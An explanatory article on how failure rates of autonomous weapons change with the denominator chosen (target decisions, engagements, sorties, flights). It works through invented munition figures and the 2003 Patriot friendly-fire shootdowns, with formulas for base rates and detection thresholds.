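# Units of failure and campaign totals for autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets

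## What a failure rate counts and what it is divided by

Once a person launches it or switches it on, an autonomous weapon uses its sensors and software to select and attack targets without further human input. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for defence. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives as examples the automatic sentry gun, the US Navy's Phalanx (a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles) and Israel's Iron Dome, which fires interceptors at rockets.

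A loitering munition can also attack autonomously. It is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In many models, an operator watches the video and picks the target. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, does this without an operator. It flies over an area for hours searching for radar signals, and when it detects one of the right type, it dives on the transmitter. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

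Anyone who wants to buy, limit or ban an autonomous weapon will ask how often it attacks the wrong target. The usual answer is a failure rate, which can easily mislead them.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take as standard the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A weapon that can do this still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can override it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the US categories rest mainly on the operator's role and much less on how advanced the technology is. Lundgren and Wood find the definition too broad for most purposes because it includes landmines and missiles that home on radars.

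An international group of government experts, meeting in Geneva under the UN convention on conventional weapons, has also characterized *lethal* autonomous weapons. The group adopted the characterization in a report on 4 September 2026, its chair told the committee preparing the Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. It largely follows the American wording and adds that the system can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life. In a UN transcript of the September talks, the chair explains that the characterization depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. It also covers systems that pick the individual object to engage when people set only the class of target. So if a crew tells a drone to look for tanks and the drone finds a particular tank itself, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

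Lundgren and Wood also object that a definition based on what a weapon *can* do excludes the weapon whenever it malfunctions, so they add the words "if properly functioning" to their own. Failure statistics likewise need to include weapons that malfunctioned, because leaving them out would undercount failures.

### One sortie, from launch to harm

One sortie is one flight or activation of one weapon, from launch until the weapon returns, attacks or runs out of time. The weapon might be a loitering munition that uses a camera to look for armoured vehicles.

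1. **Launch.** The crew sets the search area, the time limit and the class of target. The sortie count goes up by one, whatever happens next.
2. **Search.** The munition flies its pattern. It uses up time and covers ground, which gives two possible units, the hour and the square kilometre. They can come apart: a munition that circles one village all afternoon adds hours and hardly any new ground.
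3. **An object comes into view.** The camera picks up a tractor, say, or a burnt-out hull, a bus or a tank.
4. **Target decision.** The software returns one verdict on that object, attack or do not attack. Verdicts not to attack count as decisions too, and on most sorties they will be the large majority.
5. **Engagement.** If the verdict is to attack, the munition dives. An engagement is one attack actually carried out on one object or group. A loitering munition gets at most one per sortie because it destroys itself, whereas an air-defence battery can carry out many in a single activation.
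6. **Harm.** People die, or the bus turns out to be empty, or the warhead fails to go off.

Outsiders tend to overlook step 4 because a refusal to attack causes no visible damage. *Warfare* describes, for example, how Iron Dome's radar first identifies an object and the system then uses the object's direction and speed to determine whether it is a viable target. Each time the battery tracks a rocket and lets it fall in an empty field, it has made a target decision that a count of interceptor launches would miss.

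Harm comes last in the chain and makes a poor unit of exposure because it is an outcome. It can also occur without an error in target selection. Lundgren and Wood mention debris from an intercepted object falling on an inhabited area. In that case, the weapon hit the correct target and people on the ground still died. Similarly, an attack on a real tank can kill bystanders. Those deaths matter a great deal legally and morally, but an error rate for target selection doesn't measure them.

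What counts as the weapon is not settled. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and chooses what to strike is a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive. On that view, one weapon might direct hundreds of drones, and a failure rate per sortie would describe the drones better than the software that chooses the targets.

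### Failures divided by exposure

A failure rate is a count of failures divided by an exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which a failure could have happened. The US military's system-safety standard, Military Standard 882E, sets out mishap frequencies in the same way. Nobody can check a claim of "a failure rate of 1 percent" until someone has defined what counts as a failure and what counts as exposure.

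Suppose an army launches 150 of these camera-guided munitions in a month. The figures here are invented but plausible. Together the munitions fly for 200 hours, search 1,900 square kilometres and examine 2,000 objects. Ninety-nine of them each attack a different object, and the other 51 expire without attacking. Four of the 99 attacks hit civilian vehicles.

| Unit of exposure | Amount in the month | Attacks on civilian vehicles |
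|---|---|---|
| Target decision | 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Engagement | 99 | about 1 in 25 |
| Sortie | 150 | about 1 in 38 |
| Hour of flight | 200 | 1 every 50 hours |
| Square kilometre searched | 1,900 | 1 every 475 km² |

Every row describes the same four attacks, so the manufacturer can truthfully advertise a failure rate of one in 500 while a critic truthfully cites one in 25.

The per-decision figure is also the easiest to make look better than it is. If the software also logs a verdict on every hay bale and garden shed, the 2,000 examined objects become 20,000. The rate falls to one in 5,000 because more objects count as "examined", but the weapon is no safer and still destroys the same four vehicles. Video can inflate the count further, since software may score the same object in every frame. A target decision is the final verdict on an object, and counting frames instead can shrink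 the rate a hundredfold.

The numerator needs just as much care. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to prevent "unintended engagements". The causes of failure named in its 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, include human error and enemy cyber attack as well as malfunctions and faulty code. If a tired officer enters the wrong search area and the munition works correctly but hits a refugee column, an engineer might want to leave the strike out of the weapon's failure count, but an estimate of how many civilians a campaign will hit has to include it. It is sensible to count failures by what the weapon struck and to record the cause separately.

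### Missed targets, wasted attacks and wrongful engagements

Testers usually sort the results of a detection system into a table with two rows and two columns. IDA, the Institute for Defense Analyses, explains the method with a machine that checks items bound for an aircraft's hold for explosives. Each item either contains a threat or doesn't, and the machine either raises an alarm or doesn't, so there are four possible results. The month of sorties above fits the same scheme once the real targets have a number. Say that 100 of the 2,000 examined objects were real armoured vehicles:

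| | Weapon attacks | Weapon does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real target | 80 | 20 |
| Not a target | 19 | 1,881 |

Two of the four boxes hold errors, and one of those boxes holds two quite different kinds of error.

The 20 in the top row are missed targets. Each miss leaves a tank unharmed, and the harm falls on the army that launched the munition.

The 19 in the bottom row are false-target attacks, meaning attacks on anything that isn't a valid target. Suppose 15 of them hit rubble, decoys and vehicles that were already destroyed. These attacks waste munitions but usually hurt nobody.

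The remaining four are wrongful engagements, meaning false-target attacks on civilians, protected objects or one's own side. These include friendly fire, as when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003, and attacks on soldiers whom the law protects because they are wounded or surrendering. The International Committee of the Red Cross singles out these protected soldiers in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

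People often combine these errors into a single accuracy figure. The munition made 39 errors in 2,000 decisions, so it is 98 percent accurate. But a munition that never attacked anything would make only 100 errors, all of them missed tanks, and would score 95 percent. The scores differ by only three points even though the first munition hit four civilian vehicles and the second would hit none, so this figure is of no use for judging danger. From here on, "failure" means a wrongful engagement unless the text says otherwise.

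An autonomous weapon can wrongly attack a target that it has recognized correctly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried troops for a while but returned to purely civilian use before the strike. Software could correctly identify it as the same bus as yesterday and still be wrong about its status. The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, partly because their status rarely changes in this way. A test with photographs of vehicles, however large, can miss wrongful engagements that result from such changes in status.

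### Four symbols

Four quantities do most of the work in moving from one unit to another.

The false-attack rate, **f**, is the chance that the weapon attacks a given non-target it has examined. In the example it is 19 out of 1,900, or 0.01.

The hit rate, **s**, is the chance that the weapon recognises and attacks a real target it has examined. Here that is 80 out of 100, or 0.8.

**π**, the target share, is the fraction of examined objects that are real targets: 100 out of 2,000, or 0.05. (It has nothing to do with circles.)

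**η**, the object density, is the number of non-targets per square kilometre that could be mistaken for targets. The munitions encountered 1,900 of them in 1,900 square kilometres, so η is 1 per square kilometre.

An engineer can work on f and s, but they tend to rise together, because software that accepts weaker evidence will attack more tanks and also more tractors. The other two numbers depend on where and when the weapon is used, and a better camera will not change them. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a US Air Force thesis, models a search munition in a similar way. He places one target among randomly scattered false targets, takes the density of the false targets from battlefield intelligence, and works out how strict the sensor's threshold should be at each stage of the search.

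Even f can change with the setting. IDA warns that the items in a test must resemble those the system will meet in operation, and an f measured among parked trucks in a desert may not hold in a market town in wet weather. f also doesn't distinguish wasted attacks from wrongful ones. At the same f, a munition's false-target attacks will mostly hit scrap metal over an old battlefield, but mostly hit people over a road full of people fleeing. Calculating wrongful engagements from f therefore also requires the share of false-target attacks that hit someone or something protected, which is four out of 19 in the example.

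### Why the denominator matters

Any row of the first table is enough to describe last month, because each rate multiplied by its own exposure gives the same four attacks. The choice of row matters when someone uses the rate to predict a campaign total, the number of wrongful engagements over a whole campaign. If the same munitions were sent over a town where each sortie met ten times as many tractors and buses, the rate per target decision might hold steady while the rate per sortie rose steeply. A planner who had written down only "one in 38 sorties" would then badly underestimate the total.

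Official texts leave plenty of room for this mistake. The draft elements that the ICRC endorsed before the September session required that a weapon's functions be "adequately predictable and reliable". The Pentagon's directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Neither phrase specifies a unit, and a threshold of one in a thousand would be strict per sortie but very loose per target decision. In November 2026 governments gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord on these weapons, without committing to binding rules. If they ever include a numerical failure rate, they will have to decide which denominator to use and how that choice affects the total.

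## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 in four different units

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. A Patriot battery, or fire unit, has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and a set of launchers. Both times the system classified a friendly jet as an incoming missile. The later inquiries published enough numbers to calculate the failure rate in several units of measurement, and the rates range from about one in five to perhaps one in a million.

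### Two jets taken for missiles

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), it had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, heading straight for the battery. The software recognised such missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover the many models available worldwide, and the descending jet fit them. The battery also queried the aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder, a device that answers a coded radio signal, and got no reply. The British inquiry board thought the transponder had most likely lost power without a cockpit warning. The crew fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified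 the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were returning from bombing Baghdad. According to CNA (2018), the US Center for Naval Analyses, an early-warning aircraft had tracked them as friendly, but the Patriot system listed them as unknown and then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*, in which radar interference produced the track of a missile that did not exist. The battery fired at this false track, and the interceptor, which has its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead.

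### What the crews still did

The Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it holds fire until an operator authorises the attack, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes the wartime protocol as "largely automatic" and says the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks the system was designed to counter.

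People still took part in both shootdowns. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire and had about one minute to make it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier report from the Army laboratory, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Either way, the crew had little information beyond the system's classification of the target. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery.

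After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. In the F/A-18 case, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready when the missile track appeared. Hawley is convinced that the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible attack. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. CNA faults the officer for not examining the track before giving the order.

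CNA calls the functions involved automated, not autonomous, but a battery in automatic mode with its launchers ready fits the US definition of an autonomous weapon. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado chose to fire, so the rates below describe software and crew together. Hawley doubts that the crew always adds much. In his experience, an automated system in the hands of a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

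### Two failures, four denominators

In a 2007 report, Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war: nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles, all successful, and two against friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft were therefore the targets in 18 percent of engagements, the share that alarmed the Army. The Defense Science Board gives the other three measures of exposure: 41,000 coalition flights, 60 fire units and 30 days of war.

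| Unit of exposure | Amount | Wrongful engagements | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement by US units | 11 | 2 in 11 (18%) | 2% to 52% |
| Coalition aircraft flight | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| Fire-unit hour | at most 43,200 | 1 in 21,600 | 1 in 178,000 to 1 in 6,000 |
| Friendly aircraft observed (illustration) | 2 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 8.3 million to 1 in 280,000 |

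The last column gives, roughly, the range of true rates that could easily have produced two shootdowns. If the same war were fought many times, an average of one shootdown every four wars would fit the record, and so would an average of seven per war. Changing the unit doesn't narrow the range, even when the denominator is in the millions, because the uncertainty comes from having only two events. The intervals also assume that shootdowns happen independently and at a steady rate. Commanders changed the procedures after the first one, so the real uncertainty is larger.

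Each denominator has its own problem, even the engagement count, which looks the most reliable. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, gives 3 out of 12, or 25 percent, but includes an extra incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, without hurting anyone. That was friendly fire, but the Patriot never launched, so the incident doesn't belong among its engagements. Counting radar lock-ons as failures would require dividing by all radar lock-ons.

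Counting engagements also leaves out decisions to hold fire. A US military spokesperson told Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, that Patriot batteries did not fire at six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Adding those six would change 2 in 11 to 2 in 17. But then the count should also include the thousands of friendly aircraft that the batteries watched and did not fire at, which would make the percentage far smaller.

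The 41,000 counts flights by the aircraft at risk, whereas "sortie" has so far meant a sortie of the weapon. Most of these aircraft may never have come near a battery that was about to fire, so the rate of 1 in 20,500 is an average over flights with very different risks.

The figure of 43,200 hours comes from 60 fire units running day and night for 30 days. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists 54 batteries, which would make it 38,880. Counting all 30 days is a bigger problem. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific shot. A wrongful engagement was hardly possible from then on, so the later hours barely count as exposure. Counting only the two weeks up to 2 April cuts the total to about 20,000 hours and doubles the rate, to one shootdown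 in roughly 10,000 hours. The rate per flight would rise similarly.

The Board says only that the possible observations were "in the millions", so the two million in the table is an illustration. It is a reasonable figure, because if each of the 60 fire units had seen each of the 41,000 flights once, the total would be 2.46 million. The batteries stood in eight countries, so many flights were out of range of most of them, but one radar could also pick up the same aircraft several times. If Hawley's version of the F/A-18 incident is right, the fatal classification was of a phantom missile, which a count of friendly aircraft observed wouldn't include.

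### One enemy missile to 4,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board compares the nine missile engagements with the 41,000 flights and gives a ratio of 4,000 friendly to one enemy, though the exact figure is nearer 4,600. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, so practically every aircraft a Patriot crew saw was on their own side. The crews were following a protocol designed to destroy missiles before they landed, and when real targets are that scarce, even a small error rate means that many of the objects attacked are friendly.

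The Board argues from this that with millions of observations "even very-low-probability failures could result in regrettable fratricide incidents". For illustration, a system that wrongly attacks one friendly aircraft in every million it observes would shoot down two, on average, over two million observations. To reduce that average to 0.1, it would have to err only once in every 20 million observations.

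The argument is sound but incomplete, and it can make the Patriot seem nearly perfect and merely unlucky. One in a million is an average over a huge number of easy cases and a few hard ones. A jet with a dead transponder ran a far higher risk when it descended towards a battery whose software used criteria broad enough to match almost any anti-radiation missile in the world. A large air war makes it likely that some aircraft will end up in that position. The Board doesn't treat the failures as mere bad luck either, since it found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system "performed very poorly" and says this was no surprise after many training exercises.

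The Patriot killed more Royal Air Force and US Navy aircrew in flight during the war than Iraqi air defences did, even though a rate of one in 20,500 flights sounds negligible for a combat mission. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that the Tornado was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the war, and that the F/A-18's pilot was the only US Navy pilot lost in combat there.

### Which figure would have warned a commander

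Nobody could have used the most alarming figure, 18 percent, to predict the shootdowns, because its denominator depended on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles at defended areas and the batteries had engaged them all, the two shootdowns would have been 2 in 92, or about 2 percent. If Iraq had fired none, they would have been 2 in 2. A Tornado coming in to land would have faced much the same danger in each case.

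The hourly rate could mislead a commander in the other direction. At one shootdown per 21,600 hours, a single battery would run continuously for almost two and a half years, on average, before its first. Over the 30 days, an officer in charge of one battery would have faced about a 1 in 30 chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft and might well have accepted that risk, but the commander of all 60 batteries should have expected two such shootdowns.

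A rate per friendly flight would have been the most useful, because coalition planners controlled the number of flights and could have multiplied their forecast by the rate found in tests. A rate per observation would also have worked if somebody had estimated the number of observations. Without that estimate, one in a million would have sounded reassuring without letting planners predict the number of shootdowns. The rate per flight would still have depended on where the batteries were placed and which routes aircraft took home, so planners could not simply have applied a figure from one exercise to Kuwait.

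There were warnings before the shootdowns, but they were reported without the totals needed to calculate a failure rate. A military spokesperson told Boese that the Patriot system targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint exercise in March 2000 and made simulated attacks on friendly forces again in April 2002. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the automatic system misclassifying aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crew training did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the mistakes, but no test checked whether they could.

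None of these accounts gives the number of friendly flights in the exercises, so the incidents can't be converted into a rate. Even a rough rate would have been informative. Suppose, for illustration, that the exercise in 2000 included 1,000 friendly flights. Two bad targetings would then be 1 in 500, and at that rate a war with 41,000 flights would bring 82. A planner could fairly object that exercises include more difficult cases than usual and divide by ten, but about eight shootdowns would still have been reason enough to act.

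### What the two reports wanted changed

The Defense Science Board wanted the military to find and fix the fault in the encrypted friend-or-foe system and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted better links between the Patriot, early-warning aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships, because a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". Finally, it called for a protocol with more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

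Hawley's 2007 report focuses on the people. It recommends that the Army rethink the automation and the operators' roles so that soldiers make the final decision to fire, and develop far more expert crews. The Army's own inquiry had criticised training that consisted of rote drills. Hawley also blames the designers, who automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without checking whether they could handle it. Ding likewise blames a development process that collected user feedback only when the design was almost finished.

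These remedies act on different parts of the calculation. A working transponder makes the software less likely to misidentify a given aircraft. A return corridor keeps aircraft out of the situations in which the software misidentifies them, so it can reduce shootdowns per flight even if the software is no better. An alert operator stops some misidentifications from becoming engagements. The Air Force's ban on firing without its approval was the crudest remedy and, on the record, completely effective, since the Patriots launched nothing more in that war. But it also largely took them out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask permission to fire at a ballistic missile, and the coalition was lucky that no more of those missiles arrived.

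The two reports agree most closely on the remedy of more human control, which also has the weakest evidence behind it. Hawley himself had come to doubt it by 2017. He argues that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then stepping in within seconds, and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably. CNA draws a related conclusion from the F/A-18 shootdown, in which a person did give the decisive order. It favors also using human judgment earlier, in decisions such as where to put the batteries and whether to create return corridors.

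The Army gave battalion headquarters satellite radio, improved the software that identifies aircraft, and added oversight of decisions to fire. But when it tested the main software upgrade meant to fix the wartime faults, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley reports. By then DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, had recommended holding air-defence tests during joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, which would at least have supplied the missing exposure. In ground tests of the next upgrade, the Patriot again misclassified some targets and engaged some it should have left alone, according to the Pentagon's account for 2009, *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 were still occurring in tests, especially when events did not follow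 the script.

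## Per target decision and per engagement

The Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 amount to a failure rate of 18 percent per engagement, but perhaps one in a million per friendly aircraft observed. A formula converts between the two kinds of rate, and the result depends heavily on the target share, π.

### Reading the table down and across

Engineers call the two-by-two table for the month of munition sorties a confusion matrix. Here it is again with the totals added:

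| | Real target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon attacks | 80 | 19 | 99 |
| Weapon does not attack | 20 | 1,881 | 1,901 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

One column gives the weapon's hit rate s, 80 out of 100, and the other gives its false-attack rate f, 19 out of 1,900. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, puts probabilities in the boxes instead of counts. Each of his columns adds up to one because the weapon must classify every object it encounters. His simulation determines the outcome of each encounter by a random draw from these probabilities.

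The top row gives the rate per engagement. Of the 99 attacks, 19 (19 percent) hit something that wasn't a target. Those 19 mistakes are 1 percent of the non-targets examined.

People use "false alarm rate" for both. *Designing an Objective-Driven Test Method for the Comparative Performance Evaluation* (2024), which describes a method for testing counter-drone systems, defines it as false alarms divided by all alarms, the calculation along the row. A buyer who reads of a 1 percent "false alarm rate" in a brochure should ask what the 1 percent is a percentage of. This munition would make about one false-target attack in the month if the figure means 1 percent of attacks, but 19 if it means 1 percent of non-targets.

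### From one rate to the other

To keep the algebra short, assume that every non-target is protected, so that every false-target attack is a wrongful engagement. Suppose the weapon examines N objects. Of these, πN are real targets, and the weapon attacks sπN of them. The other (1−π)N are non-targets, and it attacks f(1−π)N of those. Dividing the wrongful attacks by all attacks, N cancels out:

**wrongful share of engagements = (1−π)f / [(1−π)f + πs]**

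With the table's figures, that is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.04), or 19 percent, as before. Without the assumption that every non-target is protected, only four of the 19 attacks count as wrongful, so the share drops to 4 percent. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) arrives at the same fraction using the numbers of targets and false targets per unit of area in place of π.

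Now take a much better weapon, with f = 1 in 10,000 and s = 0.9, and let it examine a million objects in three different places:

| Real targets among the objects | Correct attacks | Wrongful attacks | Wrongful share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 50 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 99 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |

Wrongful attacks only double from the top row to the bottom, while correct attacks fall by a factor of 500. The wrongful share rises 900-fold, mainly because there are fewer tanks to hit. This could happen to one army within a single campaign. In the first week its munitions encounter an armoured column, and a month later the column is gone and the roads are full of returning families. The rate per engagement would rise sharply even though the software had not changed.

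The number of wrongful attacks per correct one is f/s multiplied by the number of non-targets per target, a version of the formula that is easier to use in one's head. In the bottom row, that is 1/9,000 times 999, or about one wrongful attack for every nine correct ones. Reducing the wrongful share in that row to 1 percent would require an f of about 1 in 110,000.

### What carries over to another theatre

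A per-engagement rate measured in one theatre can't be applied in another, because it depends on the first theatre's target share. An analyst who knew s and π for the first theatre could calculate f and use it to estimate the rate in the second, but would need a record of the objects the weapon examined and did not attack.

The false-attack rate f applies better to other areas, since it doesn't depend on the number of tanks there. But it is an average over the non-targets the weapon encountered. Jacques gives an example with three types of non-target, which a munition falsely attacks 5, 10 and 20 percent of the time. If they make up 60, 10 and 30 percent of the non-targets, f is 10 percent. If the same munition is used in a region where the proportions are 10, 10 and 80 percent, f rises to 17.5 percent.

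One remedy is to measure f separately for each type of non-target. Jacques's larger matrix does this, with a column for each type and one for everything else. He notes that it can also be used to estimate damage to civilian vehicles. A planner could then weight the columns to suit the new region. This is much better than a single average, but it only works for types that testers thought to include.

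Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, tested the other types. They trained neural networks to recognise ten vehicle types in radar images and to reject three more. Then they added "confusers", vehicle types that the networks had never seen and should also have rejected. A group of 25 networks voting together correctly identified 92 percent of the images of the ten targets. When the test included confusers and the networks could reject images, accuracy over the whole set was 74 percent. Much of the loss came from confusers that the networks mistook for two of the ten target types. In a weapon, each of those errors could become an attack. For such look-alikes, f would be high, even if it were close to zero for haystacks.

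### What counts as one decision

All this assumes that somebody can count the decisions, which is hard. Suppose a munition's camera films a tractor for ten seconds at 25 frames a second. The software may score all 250 frames. A tracking program then links the scores into one moving object, and a final rule decides whether to treat that object as a target. An analyst could count this as 250 decisions or as one.

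Measuring false-target attacks per frame makes the weapon look better than measuring them per object. If the munition watched each of the 1,900 non-targets for ten seconds at 25 frames per second, it processed 475,000 frames of them, and its 19 false-target attacks amount to one per 25,000 frames, compared with one per 100 objects. Doubling the camera's frame rate would change this to one per 50,000 frames, though the munition would still attack the same 19 objects.

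Mistaking a rate per frame for f is also dangerous. Suppose the software wrongly detects a tank in one frame out of 10,000, and the weapon attacks as soon as the software detects a tank in any frame. If the errors in different frames were independent, the chance of an attack on the tractor within 250 frames would be 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^250, or about 2.5 percent. After an hour over the same farmyard, an attack would be practically certain.

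Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic. A tractor that doesn't look like a tank in one frame probably won't in the next, and if every frame gave the same answer, 250 looks would be no riskier than one. The actual risk is between these two extremes. In Jacques's example with three types of non-target, one munition has a 10 percent chance of falsely reporting an unknown object as a target. If it does, the chance that another munition makes the same mistake is 14.5 percent, because the first error makes it more likely that the object is of a confusing type. With two looks, the chance of at least one false report is 18.6 percent. Jacques expects the errors to match more closely when both munitions fly the same path in the same direction, and consecutive video frames are an extreme case.

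Designers can also benefit from repeated looks by requiring them to agree. Jacques models a pair of munitions that attack only if both report a target. If their errors are independent, this squares both rates, so f falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and s from 0.8 to 0.64. The benefit is smaller if the munitions tend to make the same mistakes, and it also depends on the battlefield. In one of his simulations, with many false targets and weak warheads, requiring confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from 14 to 38 percent. With few false targets and more lethal warheads, it lowered the chance slightly, from 72 to 70 percent, because the two munitions sometimes failed to agree on a real target.

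Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, propose a similar arrangement, in which the machine can veto a person's attack but never order one. Their error table has eight rows, because the object may or may not be protected, and the operator and the machine may each judge it protected or not. Four rows involve a protected object, and the attack goes ahead in only one of them, where both operator and machine miss its protected status. But they may miss it for the same reason. Devitt and colleagues mention that a pilot using an infrared sensor may be unable to make out a coloured emblem such as a red cross. Software using the same infrared image would have the same trouble.

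Civilian researchers have faced the counting problem too. For years, most of them tested pedestrian detectors on small cropped windows. *Effective Pedestrian Detection Using Center-symmetric Local Binary/Trinary Patterns* (2010) explains why a detector could have a poor score per image despite a good score per window. The windows left out some mistakes that detectors make in full scenes, such as false detections on body parts, and the software could learn to exploit the edges of the crops. *Reducing False Alarms in Video Surveillance by Deep Feature Statistical Modeling* (2023) warns that an algorithm with high scores per pixel may still raise a considerable number of false alarms per object.

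Recent work on detecting drones uses several units. *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (2026) distinguishes the number of false alarms per frame from the share of empty frames with any alarm. Five alarms in one empty frame count as five under the first measure and one under the second. The paper's main comparison allows half a false alarm per frame. At 25 frames a second, that would be about 12 every second, which is tolerable for raw detections that later software will filter but far too many for attacks. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026), on tracking drones with mobile-phone base stations, counts false objects per frame and then, after more filtering, scores whole flight paths.

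The unit used so far is the final verdict on an object. Its advantage is that an investigator can compare it with what happened on the ground, where the tractor was either attacked or left alone. All the frames and passes that led to the verdict count as part of it, so f depends on how long the weapon observed the object. A value measured over ten-second looks may not hold for a munition that circles for an hour.

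Someone also has to define "examined". *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition with imaging radar, divides the task into two stages. A detector finds possible targets in a large image, and a classifier then identifies them. Suppose the detector discards 1,700 of 1,900 non-targets and the classifier wrongly accepts 19 of the remaining 200. The classifier's false-attack rate is then 9.5 percent, and the whole system's is 1 percent. A planner can use either rate with the matching count of objects, but one who applied the system's 1 percent to the classifier's 200 candidates would expect two false-target attacks instead of 19.

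### More tanks, more tractors

Recognition software usually gives each object a score, and the weapon attacks if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both s and f. Kish and colleagues describe this trade-off with a curve, f = s / [(1−c)s + c], in which a larger c means a better sensor. They use c = 100 in all their examples. The last column here applies the conversion formula to their curve:

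| Hit rate s | False-attack rate f | Wrongful share if 1 object in 100 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 90% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 98% |

Catching the last few tanks adds by far the most false-target attacks per tank. Raising the fraction of tanks caught from 0.9 to 0.99 catches nine more out of every hundred but makes false-target attacks six times as common.

A strict threshold can't make up for a poor sensor when targets are rare. On this curve f/s never falls below 1/c, so with c = 100 and one target in 100 objects, about half of the attacks would be wrongful even with a threshold so strict that the weapon hardly ever attacked. The weapon in the earlier example, with f = 1 in 10,000 at s = 0.9, would need a c of about 90,000.

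How much a stricter threshold reduces military value depends on the situation. Kish and colleagues calculate the best setting for a munition that can attack only once and meets ten false targets for every real one. With no limit on the chance of attacking a false target, the munition should accept only about half of the real targets it sees, because there will be others further on and a false target would use up its only warhead. At that setting, it has a 79 percent chance of attacking a real target and a 16 percent chance of attacking a false one. If the planner caps the chance of attacking a false target at 10 percent, the chance of attacking a real one drops only to 71 percent.

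That tradeoff is good, but it is far worse in another of their scenarios, where the munition looks for a single target near a known position and searches far beyond that position. Capping the chance of a false-target attack at 20 percent then cuts the chance of success from 62 to 6 percent if the threshold stays fixed throughout the flight. Letting the munition turn off its sensor once it has covered the likely area works substantially better.

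Real detectors also show the trade-off. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained a small and a large version of the same detector to find drones in thermal video. The small version found 58 percent of the drones, but 37 percent of its detections were false. The large version found only 46 percent of the drones, but just 3 percent of its detections were false. Reporting only a false-attack rate or only a hit rate would hide this trade-off.

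### Recognition accuracy in recent tests

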